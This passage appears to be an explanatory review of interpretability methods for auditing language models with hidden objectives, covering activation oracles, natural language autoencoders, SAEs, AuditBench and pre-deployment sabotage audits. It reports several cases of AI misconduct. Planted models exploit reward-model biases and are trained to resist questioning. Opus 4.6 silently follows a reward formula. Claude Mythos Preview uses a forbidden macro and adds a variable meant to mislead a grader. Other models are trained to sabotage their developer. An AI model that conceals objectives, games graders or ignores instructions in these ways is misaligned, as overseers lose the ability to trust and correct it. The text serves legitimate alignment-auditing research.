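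Because the investigator has to ask a question, the oracle may guess from the question instead of reading the activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles often answer even at low confidence, and that about half of the free-text answers in one evaluation were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts, so a model may have a hidden aim even if the oracle doesn't report one.

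Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat h, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2$$

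A description scores well if it lets the second model recover $h$, even if the description is false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an NLA that started out making implausible claims eventually explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims about the text, though broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that didn't.

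#### The same game without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the original Haiku model to an AI investigator. Earlier agents, from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the planted documents and failed with one trained without them. This time, both the SAE and the NLA were trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the investigator found the root cause in 12–15% of runs when it had the NLA but no access to training data, and in under 3% with other tools. The SAE had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

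The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents, and it did not need the documents themselves. The NLA also had to read the right layer. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases. When the investigator could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the NLA did not help further. When it also had the data from later training, it mostly searched the later data, and the NLA raised its success rate.

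Training an NLA longer or better may not close the gap. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better inputs to the NLA did not help. They also cite a finding that several such tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This matters because a claim about a hidden objective is largely a claim about what the model would do in other situations.

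### Knowing, concealing and pursuing

These studies bear on three kinds of feature that are easy to confuse:

| Kind of feature | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| About reward models | Activity on text about them and during the biased behaviour | Found in Haiku; a feature with mixed meanings in Llama |
| Active during concealment | Removing it makes the model confess | Only a correlation, partly due to wording |
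| Setting the objective | Changing it makes the model competently pursue something else | None |

Even a win in the NLA game is mostly evidence of the model's knowledge, because the grader gave credit for showing that the model knows its quirks match documented reward-model biases. A model could have that knowledge without being motivated by it, as Haiku did after reading the documents but before learning to exploit the biases.

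An edit can also change what a model believes about reward models without changing its objective. If researchers made the model believe that reward models like vanilla, it should start putting vanilla in recipes, but it would still be trying to please reward models. If they instead replaced the objective, for example by making the model try to please mathematicians, it should follow new preferences that an article attributes to mathematicians and ignore those of reward models.

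In the closest experiment so far, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. This made the model give odd numbers far more often, and random vectors had less effect. The edit seems to have changed the model's belief about which answer would be rewarded and left any tendency to seek reward in place. The original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through the public version of the model.

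### Objectives that nobody planted

The planted objective was unusually easy to put into words because the training documents stated it explicitly. Marks and colleagues warn that a real objective might arise from many scattered influences and never be stated in the data. This limitation is hard to fix, because the general objective largely failed to form in their control, which left out the documents.

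*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the method of planting a hidden behaviour matters. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. An AI investigator had ten guesses per run to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to complete.

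Tools that read or edit activations helped on one group of document-trained models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on models trained from demonstrations. SAEs gave little benefit on any group. These results partly depend on the investigator, because a tool could produce good evidence that the investigator failed to use. Still, an objective that arose in ordinary training would probably be more like the behaviours trained from demonstrations than those trained from documents, so the success with Haiku is a poor guide to real audits.

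Planted objectives may be harder to expose than real ones in one respect, because developers trained the models to resist questioning. A model with an unplanned objective might not have had such training, and might reveal the objective when asked.

NLAs have already helped explain behaviour that nobody planned. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched language, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a programming shortcut, after being told not to, and added a variable indicating that it had used none. The NLA described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The researchers confirmed the cause of the language switching from the data, but the switching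 was a learned habit rather than a goal. The macro case looks more like a goal, but it is a single episode and the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA.

Researchers could produce an objective closer to an unplanned one by training a model on rewards from a flawed grader without describing the flaws to it. They could then test the model on held-out flaws to establish what it had learned to pursue before giving it to investigators.

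Those investigators would also need some models with nothing wrong with them, because the teams in the 2025 game knew there was a problem to find, while real auditors don't know whether there is one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two such models. A person working with an AI investigator cleared both and caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, though none of the three had learned to hide it. Two harmless models are too few to estimate how often an audit would report an objective that isn't there.
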